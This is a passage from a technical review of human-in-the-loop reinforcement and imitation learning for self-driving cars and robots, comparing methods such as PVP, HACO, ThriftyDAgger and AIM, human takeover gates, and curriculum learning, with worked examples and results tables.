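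If the car and the human choose the same action during a takeover, the formula pushes that action's score towards both +1 and −1, and the loss is lowest at 0. A human who keeps driving after the car has learned what to do will therefore lower the score of the correct action.

Like HACO, PVP spreads the labels with the recursive equation, minus the reward:

Q(s, a) ≈ γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

PVP applies this to everything the vehicle did, whoever was driving. The policy then learns to choose the action with the highest score. Unlike HACO, PVP has no separate intervention value and no entropy term.

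### A three-state example

Suppose a car passes through three states: far from a parked van, closer to it, and right behind it. It drives straight in the first two, and the human doesn't intervene. In the third it proposes to steer right, but the human takes over and steers left. All scores start at 0, and γ is 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple (the experiments used 0.99).

| State and action | After labelling | After one update | After two updates |
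|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the van, left (human) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Behind the van, right (car) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closer, straight | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Far away, straight | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The +1 moves back one state per update, shrinking by a tenth each time. In practice the scores are usually a little lower, because the recursive equation also affects the score of the human's action.

The −1 doesn't propagate to earlier steps, because the update uses the score of the action the policy would choose next, and a policy that has learned the labels chooses left. PVP therefore teaches the car what to do behind the van, but not that driving up to it was a mistake.

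If there were also a side road on which nobody ever took over, its scores would have to satisfy Q = 0.9 × Q, so they would all be 0. PVP would rank the road with the van higher, at 0.81. RLIF would rank the side road higher, because driving straight towards the van scores −1 in the second state and, if the car has tried nothing else in that state, −0.9 in the first.

This matters less if people also drive on ordinary stretches of road, since those steps also get +1 labels. Peng and colleagues advised their participants to do all the driving for the first drive or two. A car that has learned to steer left can also pass the van safely, so its preference for that road isn't necessarily dangerous. But PVP has no term that directly discourages the car from getting into situations where people take over.

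The methods also differ on the earlier five-step example of a car drifting towards a parked van:

| Step | Kendall and colleagues | RLIF | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road clear | Speed | 0 | No label |
| 2. Drift begins | Speed, then the drive ends | −1 | No label |
| 3. Takeover | Not used | 0 | +1 for −0.40, −1 for +0.15 |
| 4. Past the van | Not used | 0 | +1 for −0.20, −1 for −0.10 |
| 5. Person lets go | New drive | 0 | No label |

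RLIF penalises the drift itself. PVP gives more information about step 3, but its −1 at step 4 is harsh because the car was already steering left.

### PVP's results by simulator and device

Peng and colleagues tested PVP in two driving simulators, in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and in a simple grid world. The most complete comparison used the MetaDrive simulator with keyboard control, 50 training maps and 50 test maps.

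| Method | Steps driven by the human | Total steps | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| SAC (no human) | – | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |

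PVP matched the best reinforcement learner in a twenty-fifth of the steps. The researchers reported the best saved version of each policy, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

Removing the recursive equation and keeping only the labels cut the success rate from 86% to 22%, so most of PVP's benefit depends on spreading the labels to other steps.

In CARLA, PVP succeeded on 73% of drives after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for Intervention Weighted Regression, 47% for HG-DAgger and 40% for HACO. Two reinforcement learners never succeeded in a million steps. These experiments used the same town for training and testing, unlike the HACO experiments. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, PVP learned its routes in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps.

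The CARLA experiments also tested PVP's design choices, mostly with one run each:

- Each training batch contains equal numbers of human and car steps. Without this rule, success fell to 33%. The car sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, because the human had shown it for only a few steps.
- The policy always picks the same action in the same state. When Peng and colleagues added randomness, success fell to 20%, and the supervisors said the car swerved too unpredictably for them to respond in time.
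- When they removed the squares from the loss, success fell to 27%.

They also repeated the MetaDrive experiment with three control devices.

| Device | PVP success | HACO success | PVP: share of steps driven by the human | HACO: share of steps driven by the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 81% | 36% | 26% | 53% |
| Gamepad | 92% | 0% | 19% | 71% |
| Keyboard | 86% | 14% | 37% | 48% |

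Peng and colleagues' explanation is that people push a gamepad's stick as far as it goes. HACO raises the scores of these extreme actions without limit, so the car learns to oversteer. A keyboard changes the steering in small increments, and a wheel produces the fewest extreme actions. The order of HACO's results across the three devices fits this explanation, as does the drop in PVP's performance without the squares.

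The five participants, all college students with driving licences, also rated the methods out of 5. A higher stress score meant the supervisor was more relaxed. PVP scored 4.7 for stress and HACO scored 2.3.

PVP does assume that the human's actions are good. Peng and colleagues admit that poor demonstrations damage the learning, while RLIF can tolerate them. They also give a bound on the expected discounted number of unwanted actions during training,

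(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ),

where κ and ε are the human's error rates in supervising and in driving, as in HACO's bound, and ψ is the share of steps that the human drives. With κ and ε at 0.001, ψ at 0.37 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 0.14, compared with about 10 for the corrected HACO bound. It requires the human's error rate to stay below ε wherever they take over, not just on average. It also depends only on the takeover rule, so it would apply equally to HACO or HG-DAgger.

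### Why HACO fell from 83% to 14%

Li and colleagues reported 83% success for HACO in MetaDrive, but HACO reached 14% in the keyboard experiment. A harder test probably doesn't explain the difference, because SAC's results are almost identical in the two papers and both used 50 training and 50 test maps. Shorter training doesn't explain it either, since HACO had 40,000 steps in the later study and 30,000 in the original.

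The input device explains some of the gap. Li and colleagues used a steering wheel, and in the later study, switching from the keyboard to a wheel raised HACO's success rate from 14% to 36%, which still leaves a gap of 47 percentage points.

The supervisors' habits may account for much of the rest. The person drove 28% of the steps in the original experiments, while people drove about half of them in the later study, even with the wheel. Peng and colleagues told participants to step in whenever they would have driven differently, even if they saw no danger. Li and colleagues had already found that HACO's success rate dropped to 40% when the supervisor took over less often but for longer. That is close to the later study's 36%, but the cause may have been different.

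Chance is another possible explanation, because the later paper seems to have run HACO only once per device and gives no spread for its results. A change in the software could also have contributed. Huang and colleagues also report 83% for HACO, but their violation counts are so close to the original ones that it is unclear whether they reran it.

A third group later tested some of the same methods with a steering wheel, on 20 training maps and 10 test maps. The table shows how much each method's success varied between studies.

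| Method | Li and colleagues | Peng and colleagues, keyboard | *From Learning to Mastery*, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | 30% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 64% | 47% | 70% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | – |
| PVP | – | 86% | 80% |

Each score depends on the method, the human supervisor and the control device, so comparing one paper's 83% with another's 86% is risky, even if both used the same simulator. Comparisons within a study are safer, but they need several supervisors and repeated runs, and few of these papers have both. PVP looks better than HACO on every device that Peng and colleagues tried, but the keyboard result exaggerates the difference. The wheel is closer to HACO's original setup, and with it PVP scores 81% and HACO 36%.

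### H-DSAC: proxy values with a spread

The third group's own method, H-DSAC, combines PVP with a reinforcement learner that estimates a range of possible values for each action. For this, *From Learning to Mastery* describes a network that outputs an average Q and a spread σ. The targets are still +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one. The pull of a human label on the average is

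(1 − Q) / σ².

If Q is 0.2, the pull is 0.8 when σ is 1 and 3.2 when σ is 0.5. Labels therefore move confident estimates more than uncertain ones. The printed update for rejected actions has +1 where the target should be −1. This is presumably a mistake, because it would pull the values of rejected actions toward +1.

The car chooses actions by their average score plus an entropy term. The spread of scores changes how the car learns, but it doesn't make the car avoid an action just because the outcome is uncertain.

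| MetaDrive, 50,000 steps | PVP | H-DSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Steps driven by the human | 15,700 | 14,800 |
| Violations in training | 33.7 | 32.1 |
| Violations per test drive | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Test success | 80% | 83% |

The researchers ran both methods three times. The difference in success is within the variation between runs, but H-DSAC's car had half as many violations per test drive, a difference well outside that variation. Randomness in the policy ruined PVP's performance in CARLA, but H-DSAC keeps some and still had fewer violations, so randomness may not always be harmful.

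The same paper used PVP's labels to train a real vehicle, whereas Peng and colleagues had stayed in simulation to avoid putting people at risk. The vehicle trained on campus roads at Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Software turned its laser scans into 240 distance readings, as in MetaDrive. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is about 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two.

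At first the vehicle drove almost at random and needed frequent takeovers. Takeovers became rarer until about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced busier traffic and the takeover rate jumped. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the training route alone. In tests it also got past an obstacle and a stationary vehicle on a second route, and through a busy junction.

This goes well beyond Kendall and colleagues' lane following on an empty road. But the results only describe individual drives, with no success rate or comparison with another method on the same roads. They show that a car can learn from PVP's labels in real traffic, but they don't establish how safely it drives afterwards.

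### Keeping the written reward as well

PVP's success rate fell from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive and from 73% to 47% in CARLA when a hand-written reward was added. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward and what people want. They didn't repeat the runs with a reward, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Keeping the reward may still be useful, because it gives the car feedback when takeovers become rare, and the car can learn from it that a clumsy human action led to a poor result.

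*Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents Hug-DRL, a method that feeds the human's actions into the training of an ordinary deep reinforcement learner in real time. The learner can thus improve both by following the human's guidance and by seeking reward.

Wu and colleagues tested their method with 40 participants, compared with five in the PVP study and one per experiment in the HACO study. They report that human guidance made training faster and improved the final policy, and that participants didn't need any particular expertise or experience. If that holds up, it addresses a practical worry about methods that treat every human action as correct, since most drivers are not experts at supervising a partly trained car.

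*Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that uses a small number of imperfect human demonstrations to speed up early training, then lets the car explore more. On three safety-critical driving tasks, the method improved sample efficiency by 167% over standard reinforcement learning and performance by 14% over an earlier human-guided method. The researchers also transferred the policy from simulation to a real vehicle.

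### Getting more from each takeover

A vehicle already in service may drive for a long time between takeovers, and a written reward doesn't solve this scarcity. PVP's equal batches reuse old takeovers more often but don't create new examples. *DTCCL* (2025) does this for self-driving buses. After each disengagement, a remote computer generates variations of the scene in which the surrounding road users move differently but the bus's route stays the same. Some variations serve as positive examples and others as negative ones, and the policy learns to tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

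On urban bus routes, this method improved overall planning performance by 48.6% compared with direct retraining. As in PVP, one takeover produces both good and bad examples. But the updates run without human supervision, so the person only signals when something went wrong, and software determines what the bus should learn from it.

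## Who decides when control changes hands

Nearly all the learning rules so far depend on a person to notice when a takeover is needed. If the person reacts late, HG-DAgger learns from a last-second swerve, and RLIF may penalise the wrong step. Researchers have therefore tried letting software decide instead.

The gate decides when control changes hands, and it can be a person or software. A software gate, called an agent gate, calculates a score from the car's situation and its proposed action, and calls the person when the score crosses a threshold. The software can't compare its action with the person's until the person is driving, so most agent gates have a separate rule for handing control back.

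Both kinds of gate can miss a danger, which can cause a crash, or trigger an unnecessary takeover. Unnecessary takeovers waste human time, and with methods such as RLIF and HACO they can also teach the car to avoid good driving.

### How quickly people take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, compared mean takeover times from 129 studies. The cars had level 2 automation or higher. At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises.

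Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when they had experienced a takeover earlier in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. A sound or vibration led to faster takeovers than a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

A human-gated system gives no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. But a driver who expects a warning has less reason to watch the road, and looking away is also associated with slower takeovers.

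Average response times also don't show the slow drivers who matter most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of lecture slides, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have been much slower than the mean, and that collisions are outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured how long people took, not how well they then drove. A driver who grabbed the wheel within a second but swerved into the next lane would therefore count as fast.

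Takeover times also do not measure how often people take over from a car that is driving well. Showing the supervisor the car's predicted path may reduce such takeovers, but a person still has to monitor the car.

### Predicting where the car and the driver will differ

DAgger asks an expert to label every situation the learner gets into. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced this work with SafeDAgger, which uses a second network as the gate:

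1. The expert drives, and the computer trains a driving policy on the recording.
2. The computer compares the policy's steering with the expert's on recorded frames. It labels a frame unsafe if the squared difference exceeds a threshold τ.
3. The second network learns to predict this label without seeing the expert's answer.
4. The policy drives, and the expert takes over whenever the second network predicts "unsafe".
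5. Only the frames flagged as unsafe join the training data, with the expert's actions. Both networks train again, and the cycle repeats.

Zhang and Cho set the threshold τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the first round of training, about 22% of frames exceeded this threshold.

SafeDAgger was tested in TORCS, a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. With the gate switched on, even the first policy completed its test laps without leaving the track. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds, the policy could drive the test tracks alone. DAgger improved more slowly when trained on the same number of frames, chosen at random from a much larger collection, so SafeDAgger's choice of frames helped.

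The safety label compares only steering, so it can miss a failure to brake. When the car approaches a stopped lorry, for example, the policy and the expert may both steer straight while only the expert brakes. The steering difference is then 0, so the label is "safe". In practice, the network tended to flag frames with other cars in them, perhaps because the expert often changed lanes in those frames.

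The gate also works from the driving network's internal representation of the image. If that representation leaves out a pedestrian, the gate can't react to them either.

### Using disagreement between networks

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several networks to do the same job and measure how much they disagree. Networks trained on the same examples usually agree in situations like those examples and diverge elsewhere. The learner may act only if it passes two tests:

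- ‖ā − a_h‖² ≤ τ, where ā is the average of the networks' actions and a_h is the expert's action;
- σ² ≤ χ, where σ² is the variance of the networks' actions and χ is a second threshold.

They call these the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule.

Suppose five networks approach the crate from the earlier example. Three steer left at −0.4 and two steer right at +0.4. Steering at their average, −0.08, would hit the crate, but the variance is about 0.15, so the expert takes over if the threshold χ is 0.01. On a clear road, where the five commands might be −0.02, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, the variance is about 0.0001 and the learner may continue.

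The discrepancy rule is awkward with a human expert because it depends on what the expert would do while the learner is driving. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, describes the expert as supplying an action at every step. This requirement brings back the problem of steering from the passenger seat. The doubt rule needs no human action, so it can work as an agent gate by itself.

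Menda and colleagues tested both rules in simulation on a pendulum and a running robot, with software as the expert. The discrepancy rule sometimes let the learner act in dangerous states because its action happened to match the expert's. On the robot, the doubt rule produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. They ran no driving tests, but Kelly and colleagues later calibrated a similar measure of doubt on a real car.

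However, the networks can agree even when the situation is dangerous. If all five have seen hundreds of narrow gaps between parked cars, they may agree closely and still be a few centimetres off. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar situations as safe, and that it may fail where the expert must often pass close to danger.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two later driving examples of the same problem. In one, a car ahead turned sharply and the human supervisor intervened, but the networks' disagreement gave no warning. In the other, the disagreement triggered a request even though the learner was already taking a bend correctly.

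### Setting a budget for human time

To catch dangers that are familiar, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine disagreement, which they call novelty, with a measure of risk:

risk = 1 − Q_goal(s, a).

Q_goal is the estimated chance that the robot will finish its task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later success counting for less. The robot calls a person if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This stricter test prevents rapid switching.

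The person chooses a budget, and the software sets each threshold so that the matching share of previously visited states lies above it. With a budget of 10%, only the riskiest tenth of states trigger a request.

Suppose a car records risk scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90 over ten steps. Nine of the ten are at or below 0.40, so 0.40 becomes the threshold. The table shows what happens when the car's driving or the road changes.

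| Situation | Threshold | Requests in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.40 | 1, at a risk of 0.90 |
| Training cuts every risk to a tenth, old threshold | 0.40 | 0 |
| Training cuts every risk to a tenth, new threshold | 0.04 | 1, at a risk of 0.09 |
| Harder road with risks of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, old threshold | 0.40 | 3 |
| Harder road with risks of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, new threshold | 0.80 | 1, at a risk of 0.90 |

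If the software recalculates the threshold after training, the improved car still calls for help once in ten steps. It does so at a risk of 0.09, although it had earlier driven alone at 0.40. On the harder road, recalculation makes the car drive alone at risks of 0.70 and 0.80. The budget controls how often the car calls for help, not how much risk it accepts. Recalculating from a long record weakens both effects, because a few new steps barely change the threshold.

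The budget also counts requests for help, not the time people spend driving. With a 10% budget, if the car requests help after every ten steps it drives on average and each takeover lasts five steps, the person drives a third of the time.

In Hoque and colleagues' experiment, a simulated robot arm threaded a ring onto a cylinder. They set a budget of 1% of steps for requests that a person take over. The novelty rule triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and the risk rule on 0.79%, nearly twice the budget in total. Once called, the person often stayed in control for a long time.

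| Gate | Takeovers per attempt | Human steps per attempt | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| Human decides (HG-DAgger) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer takeovers. The takeover figures cover successful training attempts, in which the person supplied about 42% of the steps with ThriftyDAgger. This gave the robot twice as much human driving to learn from as with HG-DAgger, so it is hard to credit the whole gain to better timing. More data can't explain the whole gain either, since ThriftyDAgger without the novelty rule had 35 human steps per attempt and succeeded only 49% of the time.

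Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

burden = number of takeovers × (switching delay + human steps per takeover).

If each takeover adds a switching burden equivalent to 20 steps, ten takeovers of five steps each have a total burden of 250, while two takeovers of 25 steps each have a total burden of 90. The person drives for 50 steps in both cases. By this measure, a gate that rarely triggers takeovers can be worth using even if each one lasts longer.

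### Learning the gate from takeovers

Software can also imitate the person's decisions to step in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee a reinforcement learner for four hours as it played Atari games. They trained a second network to predict when the person would intervene, so that it could take over blocking dangerous actions.

When the catastrophes belonged to a simple class, this prevented all of them without affecting how well the agent learned. A standard reinforcement learner failed because it forgot how to avoid catastrophes as training went on.

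Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human labour the method would need in harder environments and concluded that the amount would be infeasible. Rare dangers take a long time to observe. If a danger appears once every ten hours and the network needs 100 examples of it, somebody has to watch for 1,000 hours, and a car faces many different rare dangers.

A fixed record of takeovers also goes out of date as the learner improves. Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) addresses this by comparing old human actions with what the policy would do now. It learns a score Q_I, where a high value means that a takeover is likely, by minimising

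(Q_I(s, a_h) + 1)² + f · (Q_I(s, a_n) − 1)².

Here a_n is the current policy's action, and f is 1 if the squared difference between a_n and a_h exceeds a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. This resembles PVP with the signs reversed, because the human's action gets −1 and a clearly different action gets +1.

At step 3 of the parked-van example, the person steered −0.40 and the car proposed +0.15. The squared difference is about 0.30, which is above the threshold ε of 0.01, so the car's action gets the label +1. If the policy later learns to steer −0.38 at that step, the squared difference falls to 0.0004 and the +1 label is removed. AIM also uses a recursive equation to spread the scores to other steps, so that the car can request help before it makes the mistake. Without spreading the scores, success fell from 82% to 57%.

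During the first two drives, a person decides when to intervene. After that, the car requests help when its score is above the 95th percentile for the states it has recorded, and it takes back control when the two actions differ by no more than ε.

Cai and colleagues expect fewer requests as the policy improves, because the scores fall. But AIM also recalculates the threshold, so about 5% of the recorded states will always exceed it, as in the budget example. If the expert drives less, it is probably because takeovers are shorter or because the car encounters fewer of the difficult states in its record.

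They compared the gates in MetaDrive, with a trained policy standing in for the person. That expert succeeded on 84% of test drives.

| Method | Who calls the takeover | Steps the expert drove | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Learner | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
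| AIM | Learner | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

Every method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Each step the expert drove counted toward this limit, and so did each step of watching if the expert, rather than the learner, decided when control changed hands. This is a reasonable way to measure attention, but it let AIM practise nearly four times as long as PVP and copy nearly five times as many expert steps. The table therefore doesn't show that software chooses better moments to switch control than a person does.

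The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is fairer because the expert drove a similar share of the steps, 24% with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger. AIM succeeded on 82% of drives against ThriftyDAgger's 58%, which suggests that it requested help at more useful moments. It didn't reduce the expert's driving overall, although its intervention rate was lower for the first 4,000 steps.

The stand-in expert also never got tired, reacted late or made a poor correction. Cai and colleagues list the lack of real people as a limitation.

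### When the person's judgement is unreliable too

People who supervise badly also give a gate bad examples to imitate. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan show a drive in the MetaDrive simulator where a gate trained on human takeovers requested human help at a safe moment. They suspect the people had been overcautious near dangerous areas. On the same drive, a gate based on disagreement did not request help while the car was pointing the wrong way.

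Their method, Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), assumes that people judge better after the event than in the moment. The software first decides when to call. The person then does three things:

1. They say whether the request was worth making.
2. They drive for a fixed number of steps.
3. They say whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one.

The gate learns from both judgements. It estimates the long-term value of calling and of not calling, and calls if calling has the higher value. The driving policy learns from RLIF's penalty of −1, applied to the step before each request. It doesn't copy the person's driving, so a clumsy correction can't directly teach it a bad habit.

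Xue and colleagues tested this with students who had little or no experience of MetaDrive. The students drove by keyboard, and the researchers added random delays and speed changes to imitate remote control. Each method had three training runs of 20,000 steps.

| Method | Steps involving the person | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP (human-gated) | 20,000 | 64 | 6.05 | 17% |
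| RLIF (human-gated) | 20,000 | 63 | 3.90 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 8.38 | 0% |
| Failure detection | 9,400 | 66 | 1.92 | 0% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 5.78 | 40% |

Failure detection is a gate that imitates human takeovers. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

Moving the decision to software did not by itself make training safer. EnsembleDAgger had fewer violations than the human-gated methods, but it involved the person in 87% of the steps. Failure detection saved more than half of the human effort but had slightly more violations. AGSA had the fewest violations and needed the least human effort.

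AGSA's trained car had more violations per drive than RLIF's, but it got further, and the two had about the same number of violations relative to the driving reward they collected. A success rate of 40% is still poor, and PVP's 17% is far below the 86% that Peng and colleagues reported with a keyboard. PVP trained for half as long here, and the added delays hurt any method that relies on a person reacting at the right moment. The test suits AGSA's assumptions, although remote supervisors do face such delays.

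In a survey, participants rated the concentration AGSA demanded at 1.6 out of 5, against 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. They were also less anxious with AGSA, which Xue and colleagues suggest was partly because they felt less responsible for safety violations. That should worry a car maker.

They also prove that the person and the learner together do at least as well as the better of the two, minus

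2ε_r / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_r is the largest error in the learned reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the best possible total is 100. An error of 0.01 makes the subtracted term 200, so the guarantee is then empty.

### When software makes the correction as well

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, software makes almost all the decisions about when control changes hands. A learned scheduler gives control of a robot arm to the policy that is learning the task, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or a program that combines prepared movements such as gripping and holding. The scheduler receives the task's reward, minus penalties for using the controller or the program and for leaving any of the three in control for long.

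Such a scheduler could overuse assistance and never detect that the learner has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve regular periods in which the learner must act without automated assistance. These periods get longer after several good attempts and shorter after unsafe ones.

The tests used one real robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The system wasn't tested on cars.

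| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (a person corrects the robot) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene (an earlier version) | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Human control almost disappeared, but either software or a person was correcting the robot for 56% of the training steps. In the ring-transfer task, the scheduler did hand control back to the learner, whose share rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%.

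Much of the success came from the prepared program. Without it, the success rate was zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues tested this. With it, a scheduler that picked options at random with fixed probabilities still succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Applying this method to driving would require a controller that can already get a car out of trouble, and the same objection applies to EGPO's trained guardian.

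A person also remained ready to stop the robot. Lin and colleagues report that most human takeovers came early in training, when the learner was more likely to get into unsafe states. The 0.77% figure includes only the steps that the person controlled, not the time they spent watching.

### How much warning the driver gets

The clearest evidence that agent gates save attention comes from Hoque and colleagues' study of ten people who each supervised three simulated robots. With agent gates, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, whereas with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched the robots continuously.

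| Gate | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people supervising three robots while playing a game got more work done by the robots than people using human gating, who had only the robots to watch. SafeDAgger interrupted people so often that the robots completed less than under human gating. Watching three robots is harder than watching one car, so ThriftyDAgger's advantage over human gating may be smaller with a single vehicle.

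The robots could also wait, and they stood idle for an average of 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 38 with SafeDAgger. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, even if the driver has not yet looked up.

To give some warning, Zhang and Cho trained SafeDAgger's gate to predict disagreement one second ahead, and saw similar results. But their expert was a program that could take over instantly. If a driver who is looking at a phone needs three seconds, a car moving at 14 metres per second travels 42 metres before they take over, 28 of them after the time of the predicted disagreement. The car needs a safe action to take until then. Braking often works, but not when another car is close behind.

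A human gate can back up the agent gate, as in UniIntervene++, where the person can always override the software. How well this works depends on how the agent gate changes the person's attention. Suppose an attentive driver misses 10% of dangers and the software misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of dangers get past both. But if the driver comes to trust the software and starts to miss half of all dangers, 10% get past both, which is no better than the attentive driver alone. The figure is higher still if heavy rain hides the same hazards from the driver and the camera, because their misses are then related.

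## Curriculum shaping: choosing what the car practises next

A gate determines who drives at a given moment, but it doesn't affect which roads the car drives on. Suppose a car drives well everywhere except at roundabouts, and one training map in 20 contains a roundabout. If software picks the maps at random, the car will spend about 19 in 20 drives practising what it already does well.

A curriculum is a choice of which tasks the learner practises and in what order. Training draws each task θ (the map, the traffic, the destination) from a distribution p(θ), and a curriculum changes p(θ) as training goes on. The changes may follow a timetable or depend on how well the learner is doing.

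Other techniques also concentrate learning on certain situations, so it's easy to mistake them for a curriculum. The roundabout shows how they differ.

| Technique | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Which drives take place | The next 20 drives all include a roundabout |
| Reward shaping | The score for each step | The car gets extra points for giving way |
| Prioritised replay | How often training reuses a stored step | Training reuses old roundabout steps five times as often |
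| Takeovers by a guardian | Which states the car reaches during a drive | The person brakes before the car pulls out, so the data contain few near misses |

Only the curriculum changes the setting of the next drive. The narrowing in the last row is a side effect of keeping the car safe, not a planned sequence of lessons.

### A person sets the difficulty

In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) had a person check the learner's progress after each tenth of the training and make the task easier, make it harder or leave it unchanged. The roles were reversed in the racing coach's fading assistance, where software adjusted the exercise for a human student.

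The three tasks were simulated, and none involved driving:

- In GridWorld, a square had to reach a goal without touching any obstacles. The person set the number of obstacles, up to five.
- In Wall-Jumper, an agent had to get over a wall. The person set the height, up to 8. Above 6.5 the agent needed to climb on a movable block.
- In SparseCrawler, a four-armed creature had to crawl to a moving target. The person set how far away the target could be.

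The learner got a substantial reward only for reaching the goal. At full difficulty, a beginner hardly ever reached it by chance, so it had almost no successes to learn from. In GridWorld, a learner that started at full difficulty failed when there were more than three obstacles, while one with a human-set curriculum succeeded with five. The crawler moved faster with the curriculum and reached one or two more targets per round.

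The results in Wall-Jumper were more mixed. Zeng and colleagues also tried raising the wall at fixed intervals, which kept the task easy for the first 3 million of 5 million steps. The agent became good at jumping low walls but then failed to adapt when it had to fetch the block. Runs guided by two different people both ended far better than this, but only one clearly beat training at full difficulty from the start, and the other matched it.

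So the benefit depends on who sets the difficulty, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had few users. Their automatic schedule also didn't adjust to the learner's progress, so the experiment doesn't show that people set difficulty better than software that measures progress.

This kind of human input seems to take little effort. The person made about ten decisions during the crawler's three hours of training, whereas HACO's supervisor had to watch the road throughout.

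### Software sets the difficulty

For driving, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, replaced the person with a program that they call the teacher. It describes each scenario as a graph, with points spaced along the road. A point can be empty or hold the learner's car, another vehicle or an obstacle. The teacher keeps a store of up to 1,000 promising scenarios and repeats one of two routines:

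1. With probability 0.2, it generates new random scenarios. It adds one to the store only if its "learning potential" beats the lowest in the store.
2. With probability 0.8, it trains the car on 32 scenarios from the store. It then makes two random edits to these scenarios, such as adding a vehicle or moving the destination, and keeps the edited versions that pass the same test.

The learning potential comes from the car's own errors of prediction. Let V(s) be the total reward the car expects from state s onwards. The surprise at step t is

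δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is positive if the step turned out better than expected. The learning potential is the average over the drive of

max(0, δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …),

with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so surprises further ahead count for less.

Suppose the car expects a total of 60 at an empty junction and collects 60. At a junction too crowded for it to handle, it expects −10 and gets −10. The potential is about 0 in both cases because the result matches the expectation. At a moderately busy junction, it expects 20 and collects 60, so the potential is high. The formula therefore favours scenarios that the car is just beginning to manage.

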